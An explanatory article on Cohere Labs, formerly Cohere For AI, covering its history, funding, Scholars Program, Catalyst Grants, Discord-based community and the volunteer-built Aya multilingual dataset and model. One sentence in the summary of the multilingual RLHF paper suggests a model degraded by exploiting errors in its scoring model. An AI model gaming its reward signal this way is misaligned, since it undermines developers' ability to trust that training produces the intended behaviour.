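# Cohere For AI's Scholars Program, research grants and open-science community

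## The lab and its case for widening who does research

Cohere Labs, called Cohere For AI until April 2025, is the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language) and sells them to businesses and governments. The lab publishes its own research and runs programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get into machine-learning research: a paid apprenticeship, grants of free access to Cohere's models, an online volunteer community, and team research events called Expeditions.

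### From FOR.ai to Cohere Labs

Cohere For AI grew out of FOR.ai, a volunteer collaboration in which newcomers to AI could work with experienced researchers. A group of friends, classmates and engineers started it in 2017. Two of its founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, went on to found Cohere with Nick Frosst in 2019. In June 2022 the company revived the group as Cohere For AI, with paid staff and corporate funding. The lab was renamed Cohere Labs in April 2025, according to its own history in *Shaping the frontier of ML research*.

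Sara Hooker, a former research scientist at Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, led the lab from its launch. In its opening announcement, Cohere For AI (2022) described a "borderless research lab" that would do fundamental research and create new ways into the field. *Exploring the Unknown, Together*, Cohere's review of the lab's first six months, reports that the lab was by then working with more than 20 other institutions.

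Hooker announced in August 2025 that she would leave the following month (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*). She planned to stay through September to oversee apprenticeship applications, and then co-founded a startup, Adaption Labs, with a former Cohere colleague (BetaKit, *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*). Marzieh Fadaee, an Amsterdam-based researcher who had worked at Cohere since early 2023, announced her appointment as Hooker's successor on 5 September (Fadaee, 2025). Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer and the former head of Meta's fundamental AI research labs, took on oversight of the lab alongside her main job of directing the company's research and product development.

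Cohere, the lab's parent company, has grown quickly. It had about 450 staff in September 2025. A year later it agreed to combine with the German firm Aleph Alpha, which would give it more than 1,000 staff and headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. When Riehl reported the deal in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), it still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to close it before the end of the year. The Canadian government is also putting $1.6 billion into Cohere, according to MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026).

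### What "non-profit" means here

At the launch, Hooker told reporters that the lab was "structured as a nonprofit" and that Cohere had created a "distinct separation" between the lab and the company to protect the lab's independence. She also said that the lab would rely on Cohere for resources and funding, according to TechCrunch's *AI startup Cohere launches a nonprofit research lab* (2022). These statements are compatible because many charities have a single donor, but such charities usually have their own boards and accounts. Neither the launch announcement nor the lab's programme pages mention a board, a separate budget or a register of non-profits. The Edinburgh Futures Institute, part of the University of Edinburgh, calls the lab a "registered non-profit" but doesn't say where it is registered.

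Other descriptions make the lab sound like a department of Cohere. In a statement to the US Senate, Cohere listed its "non-profit research lab" among its own investments in research. Applicants for the first research posts had to apply through Cohere's job board. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* calls it a "non-profit research division", and Hooker held the title of vice president of research while she ran it. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Cohere Labs now calls itself simply "Cohere's research lab", although the older wording remains on its apprenticeship page.

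It is safest to read "non-profit" as a description of its purpose, since the lab publishes its work and charges nobody to take part. There is little public evidence that it is legally independent of Cohere. Cohere pays for all of the programmes and could stop, which matters to anyone who depends on one.

### Why the field is hard to enter

The most obvious obstacle is computing power. Some of the lab's apprentices studied whether adding computer code to a model's training data makes it better at tasks unrelated to code. To find out, researchers have to train a model several times on different mixtures of data and compare the results, which takes more computing power than a laptop has. On the apprenticeship's page, *Scholars Program*, Cohere Labs gives limited resources as a main reason so few people can run large experiments.

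TechCrunch argued in 2022 that academic advances and open-source work had made sophisticated language models far easier to build than a few years before. This helps people who want to adapt or test an existing model, but it does much less for people who want to study how training works. The sums spent at the top of the field have also become enormous. One deal for cloud computing in Canada, which Cohere will use to run its models, is worth C$309 million, according to a November 2026 release from Cohere.

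Credentials are another barrier. Hooker told VentureBeat, in *Google Brain alum to helm new nonprofit AI research lab*, that the usual route into research is an undergraduate degree, a master's and a doctorate, typically in parts of the world with few points of entry. Research employers also like to see published papers, but producing a paper requires experiments, which need computing and guidance, and the people who have those mostly have research jobs already.

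Geography also limits who can work on leading models. Riehl counts Cohere and the French company Mistral as the only leading AI labs based outside the United States and China, so people in other countries have only those two employers to choose from, unless a US or Chinese lab hires them remotely. The evidence on published research is older and less exact. TechCrunch cited one study that found corporate funding of, or affiliation with, AI research grew significantly between 2008 and 2019, and another that counted 52 tenure-track AI professors, all potential supervisors, whom Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft hired away from universities between 2004 and 2018.

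### Hooker's argument

Hooker made her case in a September 2022 interview with Jeremy Kahn of Fortune. According to Kahn's article, *Expanding access to cutting edge A.I. might be the key*, she argued that able people live everywhere but only a few places offer the chance to do advanced research. In her view, those who get that chance come out of the same academic labs and tackle problems in the same way, so a lab that recruits outside that circle will find ideas that others miss. She considers geographic breadth a benefit, though she said people assume it is "a cost we are taking on".

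The easiest part of the lab's case to believe is that talent is spread more widely than opportunity. Hooker grew up in several African countries, planned to become an economist, and discovered machine learning while working as an analyst in California. Her career supports the claim, though she had to move to the United States to have it. The lab's record supports it too. Its apprentices have come from 18 countries, and a team of volunteers in Canada, the United States, India and Egypt had a paper accepted at CoLM 2025, a conference on language models.

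This evidence is limited because the lab chooses which successes to report, and a count of countries doesn't show where people trained. Someone counted under Kenya may have a doctorate from Stanford. The evidence does show that there are capable people outside the usual places, but nobody knows how many there are or how many of them never hear about such programmes.

The claim about groupthink has weaker support, mostly Hooker's own observations. In a 2025 interview with Fortune, she complained that Silicon Valley can foster mediocre ideas because so many people go to the same dinner parties and listen to the same tastemakers. She may well be right, but in the same interview she offered a different explanation, that quarterly planning and a habit of trying to solve problems with more computing power rarely lead to radical ideas. Experts had similarly complained to Wired in 2020 that corporate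 AI was fixated on projects that only people with powerful data centres could attempt.

These explanations point to different remedies. If shared schooling makes researchers think alike, recruiting from elsewhere should help. If budgets and deadlines are the cause, a newcomer from Nairobi who joins a corporate lab will soon think like everyone else there. Insider labs can also produce highly consequential new ideas. The Transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, came out of Google, and Gomez was one of its inventors.

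The lab's best evidence that wider entry improves research without slowing progress comes from its work on languages. Most models are heavily skewed towards English and a few other dominant languages. Aya, the lab's multilingual project, drew on some 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries, and Hooker says that it doubled the number of languages that generative AI covered. Breadth plainly helps the research here, because only someone who speaks Swahili well can tell whether a model's Swahili sounds natural. Hooker adds that other companies are now "scrambling to catch up" on languages, which, if right, means the lab saw something they had missed.

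The argument applies much less clearly to other subjects. Five of the eight papers on the lab's apprenticeship page are about multilingual models. The other three cover topics such as how to train certain kinds of model more efficiently, where a researcher's background gives no obvious advantage. Nobody has compared the output of the lab's recruits with what the same money would have bought through conventional hiring. Teaching beginners also takes up senior researchers' time, which is worthwhile if the beginners turn out well.

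In 2022 Kahn reported that the apprenticeship would choose people for their ideas and the projects they wanted to pursue. Applicants now don't propose a project, and the lab matches those it accepts to projects and mentors. This is probably easier for people who have never planned a study, but it also gives insiders more say over the research questions, which weakens the link between new people and new ideas.

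### Kahn's doubt

Kahn agreed with Hooker that diversity is an opportunity for business, but doubted whether her kind of lab could last. His example was OpenAI, which also began as a non-profit with radical ideas about how research should work. In 2016 it held a free "unconference" in San Francisco, a self-organising meeting meant to welcome a wider range of people and ideas than academic conferences do. Kahn wasn't sure the event had worked, and OpenAI didn't repeat it. By 2022 OpenAI had become a company that capped its investors' profits, worked closely with Microsoft and focused mainly on very large models.

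Hooker knew about this worry. It was up to the lab, she told TechCrunch, to prove that it "won't turn to venture over time".

The comparison with OpenAI is useful but slightly off. OpenAI started out independent and then needed far more money than donors would give, whereas Cohere's lab had a commercial parent from the first day. The more likely danger is that Cohere loses interest in the lab or gradually directs its work toward the company's own products. So far neither has clearly happened. The lab has kept publishing since its first head left. In a blog post on 4 December 2026, Cohere celebrated the lab's open science and grants and told the story of Irem Ergun, a researcher who joined the volunteer community four years ago and now works at the company.

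Some signs point the other way. The person who oversees the lab is also responsible for products. In its November 2026 release, Cohere promised more than 250 paid student roles by 2029 as part of a commitment to Canadian talent, but did not mention the lab. That programme is national rather than "borderless". As late as mid-July 2026, the website menu in Cohere's *Open Science* included the apprenticeship among the lab's initiatives, whereas the menu above the December post lists only the community and the grants. This is weak evidence and does not establish a closure, but Kahn's doubt gives people reason to watch for such changes.

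### Open science and open weights

Hooker told Kahn that the only requirement for members of the lab's collective was to open-source the AI systems they built. Today the lab usually uses the term "open science". In Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community*, the term covers both publishing research and models for outsiders to use and doing some of the research with them.

"Open weights" is a narrower term. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, examine it or train it further. Publishing the weights doesn't oblige a developer to publish the training data or code, or to let people use the model however they like. Cohere's *C4AI CC BY NC License*, a standard Creative Commons licence that the lab adopted for its releases, grants rights for non-commercial purposes. Downloading can also come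 with conditions. To get the files of Cohere Labs' *tiny-aya-en-thinker*, a small model from the Aya family, users must first accept the licence, give some personal information and agree to receive emails about Cohere's research and products. This is a minor nuisance for an academic, but a startup that wants to sell something built on a model under the non-commercial licence needs a different arrangement.

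Openness also carries a risk, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. Hooker acknowledged in 2022 that others might use openly published AI for misinformation or fraud. She said the subject needed "a nuanced discussion of risk", which she hoped the lab would host.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" can mean very different things, and the lab's programmes remove different obstacles.

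The Scholars Program is a full-time, remote apprenticeship that provides a salary, a mentor and the computing needed for large experiments. It can take only a handful of people each year.

Catalyst Grants provide free use of Cohere's models through an API, which lets a researcher's program send text to a model on Cohere's servers and receive the answer. This suits a university group that wants to test how a model behaves, or a charity that wants to build a tool with one. The grants don't provide processors for training models or money for living expenses.

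The open-science community helps people find collaborators. Anyone can apply, and the lab reviews applications every week. A member in a city with no AI lab can find co-authors and hear about current work, but has to do the research in their own time.

Expeditions give volunteers a short team project with a deadline. They may be more useful to a beginner than general membership, because they offer a definite question to answer and something to show at the end. But they involve only a few weeks of part-time work, much less than the eight salaried months of the Scholars Program.

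## The Scholars Program and the research grants

The Scholars Program is a temporary job whose intended result is a published paper or open-source code. According to Cohere's job advertisement, *Research Scholar*, the 2026 intake was due to run from 12 January to 29 August. Applications closed at the end of August 2025. Cohere doesn't pay for relocation or sponsor visas, so a scholar needs the right to work wherever they already live. This probably helps most applicants from poorer countries, who would otherwise have to get a visa as well as a place.

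Cohere Labs promised an "industry competitive salary" in *Charting new paths into ML research*, a trial version of the programme's page from late 2025, but gave no figure. The phrase could mean a competitive salary in San Francisco or a much lower one in Nairobi.

### How the lab chooses scholars

Cohere looks for strong engineers, who can prove their ability through open-source work, past jobs or a portfolio. One unsuccessful applicant for 2026 published the whole application, which consisted of a personal statement of under 500 words and a five-minute video about possible extensions to a recent Cohere paper (Stöffelbauer, 2025, *Cohere Labs Scholars Program 2026*).

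The video is a sensible test for beginners. Applicants need no publications or computing power, but they have to understand a current paper and think of something worth trying next. This favours people who already read papers for pleasure. Stöffelbauer had worked as a data scientist at Microsoft and Skyscanner and taught machine learning part-time at the London School of Economics, but didn't get past the first round. Though one rejection is weak evidence, it suggests that newcomers compete with experienced professionals.

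Applicants' ideas help them win a place, but the lab then matches them to its own projects. It probably never offered scholars the freedom to pursue their own, although Kahn reported in 2022 that they would. Five days before his article, the lab had announced that mentors would propose the projects and that it would match scholars to them, according to the text carried in Datanami's *Cohere For AI Announces ML Scholars Program* (2022).

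Scholars have only eight months to learn how research works, run large experiments and write them up, so a ready-made topic saves them time. The 2026 topics included efficiency, safety and work on many languages.

### Who counts as an outsider

In 2022 the lab's only selection criterion was that applicants had not published a machine-learning paper. It had dropped this rule by August 2024. In its advertisement for the 2025 intake, Cohere said it would accept published applicants because it wanted to help aspiring researchers "who face great obstacles" in entering the field, and it repeated the sentence a year later. The lab still says it is particularly interested in people with few or no papers.

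Anyone could check the old rule, but it was crude. It shut out a student in Lagos with one paper at a small workshop but let in a Stanford graduate who hadn't yet published. The new wording fixes that problem, but the lab doesn't define a great obstacle, and outsiders can't tell how it weighs one.

The change may have come earlier than the advertisements suggest. The lab credits a mid-2024 paper to its scholars but doesn't say which of the six authors was the scholar. The paper cites an earlier one that its first author, John Dang, co-wrote for ICLR 2024, one of the most competitive machine-learning conferences. If Dang was the scholar, the 2024 intake included someone with a paper at that conference.

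"Outsider" now seems to mean a good engineer who hasn't yet had a proper research job, wherever they studied. It is reasonable to help that group, but it is not the same as people kept out by geography or money, and the lab's public figures don't separate the two. Recruitment also depends on who hears about the programme. Hooker sent the call for the 2024 intake (*Cohere For AI Scholars Program*, 2023) to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, which reaches an under-represented group but mostly people already in the field.

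### Teaching a model preferences in 23 languages

Dang's paper is a good example of what a scholar project involves. Developers usually finish a chat model by giving it pairs of answers to the same question and adjusting it to favour the better one, a step called preference optimisation. Most research on this step had used English or Chinese. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested whether it would work in 23 languages at once. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known family of methods for this.)

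They started from Aya 23 8B, an Aya model with eight billion parameters, and machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. Training required a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Cohere's Command model answered in English, and software translated its answer into the target language. Command R+, which is stronger in other languages, answered in the target language directly. A third Cohere model, trained to score answers, ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. In effect, the pairs trained Aya to avoid the stilted phrasing of machine translation.

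Dang and colleagues compared two ways of training on this material. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only the prepared pairs. In RLOO, the model generates two new answers to each prompt during training, the scoring model rates both, and the training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring one.

To measure the results, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' answers to 200 test prompts with the original Aya 23's answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won, averaged over the 23 languages. Because GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie, a figure below 50% can still be an improvement.

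| Training data | Wins with DPO | Wins with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts, English only | 43.3% | 46.4% |
| 50,000 prompts, 5 languages | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| 50,000 prompts, 23 languages | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| 230,000 prompts, 23 languages | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The most useful result is that going from one training language to five under RLOO also improved the model in languages that weren't in the training data. The model trained on five languages won 54.9% of comparisons in the 18 languages left out, compared with 46.3% in unseen languages after English-only training. Having good data in only a few languages may therefore be less of a handicap than a team expects.

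Dang and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more languages and more examples. That fits the DPO results, but RLOO did no better on these prompts with 23 languages than with five. RLOO's largest run got worse after half a pass through the data, perhaps because the model had learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring model. More languages did help RLOO on a separate summarising task, where its win rate rose from 65.1% to 70.7%.

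The finished model also beat similar-sized models from Google, Meta and Mistral in 69.5% to 77.5% of comparisons. The original Aya 23 had already won 62.1% to 69.0%, so most of that lead existed before. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the comparisons, and native speakers might have judged some languages differently.

A single run could take five days on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Cohere's terms of use also forbid training models on its models' output, so Dang and colleagues needed an exception. Being inside the company mattered for this kind of work, as did having the hardware.

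### Harms that outsiders miss

A second scholar paper, on safety, had the same exception. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a model. The writers labelled about two-thirds "global", meaning that people anywhere would recognise the harm, and the rest "local". In one local prompt, the writer asks in Filipino why the Badjao should not get an education. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine school system has neglected, and a reviewer who didn't know that could easily underrate how harmful the question is.

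The researchers used some of these prompts to generate training examples, then trained a version of Aya 23 8B in six of the languages. Safety examples made up 15% of the mixture. The recipe that best balanced safety and usefulness trained the model on preferred answers, then applied DPO. It cut harmful answers by 54.7%. On ordinary questions, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers 71% of the time, so the added safety didn't make the model less useful in conversation, though the model did get somewhat worse at translation.

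The oddest finding is that training only on local examples reduced global harms by 77.8%, while training only on global examples reduced them by just 66.2%. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the model learns something common to both kinds of harm, though they say the question needs more research. If the result holds elsewhere, it is a strong practical reason to recruit people who know particular places, because their examples would improve safety for everyone.

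On prompts written to provoke harm, native speakers judged 30.5% of the trained model's answers harmful, about twice GPT-4's figure of 14.4%. For the original model, the figures were 56.7% and 30.8%. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between people and GPT-4 as high, and both sets of ratings do show a large improvement, but by the human count training removed a little under half of the harmful answers. The improvement also varied by language. Harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic but only 32% in French, where local harms increased.

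### How many scholars, and is the programme still running?

Cohere Labs counts three cohorts, 18 countries, 14 published papers and more than 25 mentors for the Scholars Program. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes a Cohere post recruiting for the third cohort, and Cohere dates that post to August 2024. The third cohort must therefore be the 2025 one, so the count leaves out anyone who started in 2026.

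The lab does not give the size of the cohorts or the number of applicants. If each scholar counts towards only one country, there were at least 18 scholars, or an average of at least six a year. Without the number of applicants, someone deciding whether to leave a job for the eight-month program can't work out the odds of getting in.

Information on later careers is just as sparse. Under a heading about where scholars went next, the late-2025 page shows a row of logos, including those of Cohere itself, Stanford's AI group and Nvidia. These are impressive destinations, but one scholar is enough for a logo to be included. The row doesn't show how many scholars found research jobs, or how many would have found them without the program.

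A 2026 cohort probably ran. Cohere advertised for it and had begun rejecting applicants by September 2025, and Cohere Labs still presented the programme as current in June 2026. However, no named 2026 scholar or paper from that year has been found to confirm it. The evidence for a 2027 cohort is weaker. The lab says it opens applications each August for a January start, but no advertisement from August 2026 has been found, and the programme has since disappeared from Cohere's site menu. Cohere may have redesigned the site, and the lab may have recruited late or with little publicity. Anyone planning to apply may want to check with the lab first.

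### What a grant of credits can do

The grants reach more people than the Scholars Program at far lower cost. Cohere launched them in 2023 as the Cohere For AI Research Grant Program and made more than 20 awards that year, according to its annual review. By July 2024 the programme had supported over 75 researchers from 18 countries, according to Plushcap's summary of another Cohere post. (The scholars, counted separately, also come from 18 countries.) An unofficial, undated tally of the renamed Catalyst Grants puts the total at more than 250 awards and $350,000 in credits. If that is right, the average grant is worth about $1,400.

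With credits of that size, a researcher can send a Cohere model thousands of prompts, vary the wording or the language, and measure how often it makes things up, refuses or relies on a stereotype. Grantees can share the credits with collaborators at other institutions and ask for more when they run out.

The API credits are less useful to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, because the API doesn't expose the model's internals. Cohere can also change or retire a model before anyone repeats the experiment. The credits don't lift the ban on training other models with Cohere's output, so a grantee who wanted to repeat Dang's study would need hardware from elsewhere and their own exception to the ban.

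The grant programme began with academics. According to Plushcap's summary of Cohere's June 2024 post, the recipients include Jussi Jauhiainen and Agustín Garagorry at the University of Turku in Finland, who were building tools to tailor teaching materials to individual pupils. Luciana Benotti and Guido Ivetta at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina were working with Latin American communities to detect stereotypes in language models.

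According to Cohere Labs' *Catalyst Grant Program*, civic and public-impact organisations can now apply too, at any time of year, as long as the project is for public benefit or open-science research. The stated focus is education, healthcare, climate change and sustainability. In the acknowledgement it drafted for grantees, the lab still describes the grants as support for "academic partners", wording apparently left over from the earlier version.

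Lemy, which Cohere named in December 2026 as a recent recipient, is an example of a project under the wider remit. It is a search tool from nuAmple, a Toronto non-profit, for social workers and case managers who need to find housing, food or employment services for clients. According to a separate Cohere post, it uses Cohere's Embed model, which turns text into numbers so that software can match passages by meaning, and Rerank, which puts the most relevant results first. A caseworker who types in a client's problem can therefore find a suitable service even if its description uses different words. A project like this may never produce a paper, so it should be judged by whether caseworkers find help faster. Both of Cohere's posts are promotional, and an independent trial would be better evidence.

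### PRISM: whose preferences?

The best-known project on the list of grantees is PRISM, led by Hannah Rose Kirk at the University of Oxford. Companies adjust their chatbots to suit human preferences, but those preferences often come from a small, unrepresentative group of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries.

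Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then held six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without knowing which model had written it. The participant then continued the conversation with the model they preferred.

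The rankings depended heavily on who was asking and what they asked about. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Participants marked models down for refusing to engage. When Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody, all-male groups tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice against three random rivals. A company that tunes one chatbot to an average preference will therefore give many users a model they wouldn't have picked.

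PRISM is a study of diversity, but all its participants spoke English and found the work through Prolific, an online research platform. The sample leans white, Western and educated, and some regional results come from only a few countries.

Cohere's part in PRISM was modest. Kirk and colleagues thank six organisations for research access or credits, including Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the project also had funding from Meta, Microsoft and the US National Science Foundation, among others. At £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, the participants' pay alone came to nearly £16,000, which API credits couldn't have covered. One of the twelve authors, Max Bartolo, worked at Cohere. The grant made a valuable contribution by helping to include Cohere's models in a comparison with their rivals, but PRISM was not a product of Cohere's programme.

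### The disclosure rule

Most grantees can publish without showing Cohere anything first, but work on AI safety is an exception. A grantee who finds a vulnerability must report it to Cohere "unconditionally and immediately", and must share any safety-related papers or datasets with the lab at least four weeks before publication.

The first duty is easy to defend. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes a model give dangerous instructions and publishes it in a paper before Cohere knows about it, anyone can use it against the businesses and governments that run the model. Security researchers routinely warn software makers before publishing a flaw for the same reason, and four weeks is not a long wait by their standards.

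The second duty is harder to justify because it covers so much. Cohere Labs lists bias, hallucinations and toxicity as safety topics, so the rule would probably cover a study of Argentine stereotypes, even though it contains nothing an attacker could use. Four weeks' notice gives the company time to correct real errors, but also to prepare a rebuttal or change the model so that critics can no longer reproduce the result. Researchers may also soften their conclusions without being asked because they hope for more credits from the same people.

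The wording adds to the worry because a cautious reader could think Cohere must approve safety papers. The lab says it generally doesn't require "an approval process" for findings "except in cases involving AI safety or responsible AI", though in the details that follow it asks only for notice. The published terms also don't commit Cohere to fixing a flaw by any date.

None of this is evidence that Cohere has suppressed a result. Madeline Smith of Cohere, who wrote the grants' launch announcement, *Announcing the Cohere For AI Research Grant Program*, said in December 2026 that the company's open releases "enable independent scrutiny". She has a point about those models, because a critic can download the weights and test them without accepting a grant and its duties. Researchers who need the hosted models have to pay for access themselves or accept the rule. Cohere could remove most of the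 difficulty by limiting the four weeks to findings an attacker could use and by stating that it cannot delay or veto a paper.

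## The open-science community

Most people who take part in the lab's work belong to its open-science community, and few hold a Scholars Program position or a research grant. The community meets mainly on Discord, a group-chat service.

### Joining and finding collaborators

Successful applicants get a link to the Discord server by email within a week, according to the Cohere Labs members' guide. They introduce themselves in a channel for newcomers, then choose which groups to follow. The guide lists 17 member-run groups on subjects such as computer vision, the mathematics behind machine learning, and AI research in Africa. Four of them, including the groups on safety and healthcare, are missing from Cohere Labs' list of active programmes, so they may have stopped meeting.

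Most groups meet every two weeks for talks, paper discussions or coding. The times suit Europe, Africa and India better than East Asia. One group, for example, meets at 11 a.m. in New York, which is 8.30 p.m. in Delhi but midnight in Tokyo. People who miss a guest talk can often watch it later, since Cohere Labs has put more than 200 recordings on YouTube.

Nobody assigns members to a project. Cohere Labs advises them to introduce themselves to anyone who shares their interests, which can be hard for a shy beginner. The monthly pitching session is probably a better way to find a project. Three to five speakers each present a research idea, then spend an hour discussing the ideas with the audience and looking for collaborators.

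Members who publish may give "Cohere Labs Community" as their affiliation. This helps people who have no university or research employer to list. Anyone who publishes with no other affiliation also gets a special role on Discord.

### Becoming a lead

A member who wants to start a group first posts the idea in the general channel and asks people to give a thumbs-up if they would come. If enough do, the member sends the staff a proposal. Cohere Labs asks for two or three leads per group and expects each to volunteer for at least three months. Leads can have any level of experience. They set the schedule, find speakers and keep the conversation going between meetings. A one-off event needs only one organiser.

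In return, two staff members hold office hours every two weeks, and the lab helps with scheduling, speakers and publicity. Leads also get merchandise twice a year.

Leading an official research project is harder. The lab's operations staff check that the person has led something before, and its research staff must approve the scope. This is sensible quality control, but it lets the lab veto projects in a community it describes as led by members' interests. The lab promises project leads publicity and "increased access to tools and resources" but doesn't mention processors or money, so a team that wants to train a large model will probably have to find its own computing power.

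The lab has also set up a page on Hugging Face, Cohere Labs Community, where members can publish their own projects. The page had no public models in July 2026, though members may well publish elsewhere.

### Members, attendees and authors

At the end of 2022 the community had more than 800 members from 90 countries, according to Cohere. Cohere Labs' *Open Science Initiative* gives a figure of more than 4,500 members for 2026.

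Both figures count people who joined, so the 4,500 may include some who are no longer active. The lab calls them all "researchers", but it also welcomes students, linguists and people who are just curious.

Attendance figures are rarer. The best are for the community's free online summer school in July 2025, which drew over 2,000 registrations and more than 1,300 participants in live sessions. About two-thirds of those who registered therefore attended at least once, a good result for a free event. Ahmad Anis, a volunteer who helps to lead the Asian group, gives these numbers in Cohere Labs' *From Showing Up to Leading* (2026), but doesn't say how many people finished. He had the idea for the school after attending a machine-learning summer school in Oxford, which he thought excellent but too expensive for most people who would benefit.

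Authors are a much smaller group again, as the community's largest project shows.

### Aya: what the volunteers did

Aya began in January 2023, when members of the community decided to work together on AI for languages that developers had neglected. Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance* describes it as "a protest against how research is done" as well as a technical project.

The volunteers set out to create data for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to do what users ask from many examples of requests paired with good answers. Nearly all such examples were in English, and machine translations of them often miss local context.

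*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the volunteers filled this gap. They used a website built for the project, where they could write a new request and answer in their own language, correct an existing pair, or rate someone else's correction. The website started with about a million machine-translated pairs for them to improve. Six regional leads recruited 84 "language ambassadors", native speakers who looked for more volunteers and dealt with problems specific to their language.

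At first people could sign in only with a Discord account. The organisers then found that Discord is unpopular or inaccessible in some countries, and when they added Google sign-in, volunteers joined from several new countries. The community itself still relies on Discord, so it probably misses some of the same people.

Halfway through, the organisers introduced a score to reward quality as well as quantity:

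Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + P × C

Here E is the number of pairs a volunteer edited, and Q is the average rating that other volunteers gave those edits, from 1 to 5. C is the number of new pairs the volunteer wrote, and P is the share of their reviewed pairs that got positive feedback. A rating of 3 meant "no noticeable difference", so edits with an average rating of 3 added no points. Someone with 100 edits averaging 4.2 and 50 new pairs with 80% approval would score 160.

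After the score appeared, volunteers contributed more and wrote longer answers, in line with the guidelines. Longer answers can help a model learn to write naturally, but they aren't always better. The correlation between a pair's length and its approval rate was only 0.27.

The finished dataset, released in February 2024, has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of them from scratch and edited the rest. The lab also released a collection of 513 million pairs in 114 languages, nearly all made by translating existing datasets or fitting them into templates.

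### The model

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) used this material to train Aya 101, which follows instructions in 101 languages. They started from mT5, an older Google model with 13 billion parameters, because no stronger open model covered so many languages.

The volunteers' pairs made up only 0.7% of the training budget of 25 million examples, so Üstün and colleagues tried repeating the pairs until they filled between 10% and 25% of it. Each pair would then appear roughly 13 to 31 times during training. The rest of the training data included academic datasets, translations, and answers from Cohere's Command model.

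Professional evaluators in seven languages preferred Aya 101 about 75% of the time over a model with the same base trained on older data. This was a large improvement, but the comparison can't isolate the volunteers' contribution because the translated and machine-written data also changed.

### A few people did most of the work

The lab's figure of about 3,000 Aya researchers counts everyone who registered on the website, 2,997 people in 119 countries, according to Singh and colleagues. They credit 2,007 contributors from 110 countries in the data card at the end of their paper. They don't explain the difference, but the lower figure may leave out people who registered but never contributed.

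Even fewer people seem to have written or edited the published pairs. An average of 24.75 people worked on each of the 65 languages. That makes about 1,600 in total, counting people twice if they worked in two languages. The typical language had only 15 contributors. Volunteers contributed on five days on average, and many submitted only one or two pairs.

For 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the data. One person wrote or edited all the Zulu entries, and another did all the Sindhi. If the Zulu volunteer favoured a particular subject or formal phrasing, the Zulu data reflects that. One contributor misunderstood the format and submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic that used a piece of text as the "request" and its continuation as the "answer".

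The amount of data in each language had little to do with how many people speak it. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, had the most, with 14,597 pairs, while Kurdish had 79. Asian languages accounted for 58.8% of contributions and African languages for 27.4%. About 68% of registered users were men.

Some gaps resulted from conflict rather than a lack of enthusiasm. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started well but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. The Armenian ambassador also had to leave because of a conflict.

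Mass volunteering was very good at finding one committed person for a language, but much less good at finding twenty. A future project might do better to recruit a minimum number of people for each language than to aim for a large total.

### Was it research, and who gained?

Most Aya volunteers created data but didn't choose the question, train the model or analyse the results, so calling all 3,000 of them researchers overstates their role. Singh and colleagues reply that the field has long undervalued the people who make datasets. This is a fair point, because the dataset would be worthless without fluent speakers. Some volunteers also shaped the project, which is much closer to research than correcting a few sentences. They argued with the coordinators about what counts as a separate language, and the Telugu ambassador made sure the data included a traditional form of poetry that chatbots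 handled badly.

Volunteers received credit according to how much they contributed. They appeared on a public leaderboard, and those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions earned certificates and Aya clothing. The organisers also named the most active volunteers in the dataset's documentation. The gifts were unevenly distributed because couriers wouldn't deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

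The paper has 33 authors. Fourteen, including the first author, listed the community as their affiliation, and ten worked for Cohere or its lab. Volunteers could therefore become authors, but only about one registered user in a hundred did.

Aya's volunteers were unpaid, but Cohere paid professionals C$30 an hour to correct translated test questions for the same project. At that rate, the volunteers' pairs would have cost about half a million Canadian dollars if each took five minutes, which is only a guess. The project gave Cohere's lab valuable data and a reputation for multilingual work.

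The lab answers that it gave the results away. Both the dataset and Aya 101 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, and sell products built on them. Cohere, its competitors and small companies may all train commercial models on the volunteers' work. The Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data in 2024 for voice apps that would help people who can't read.

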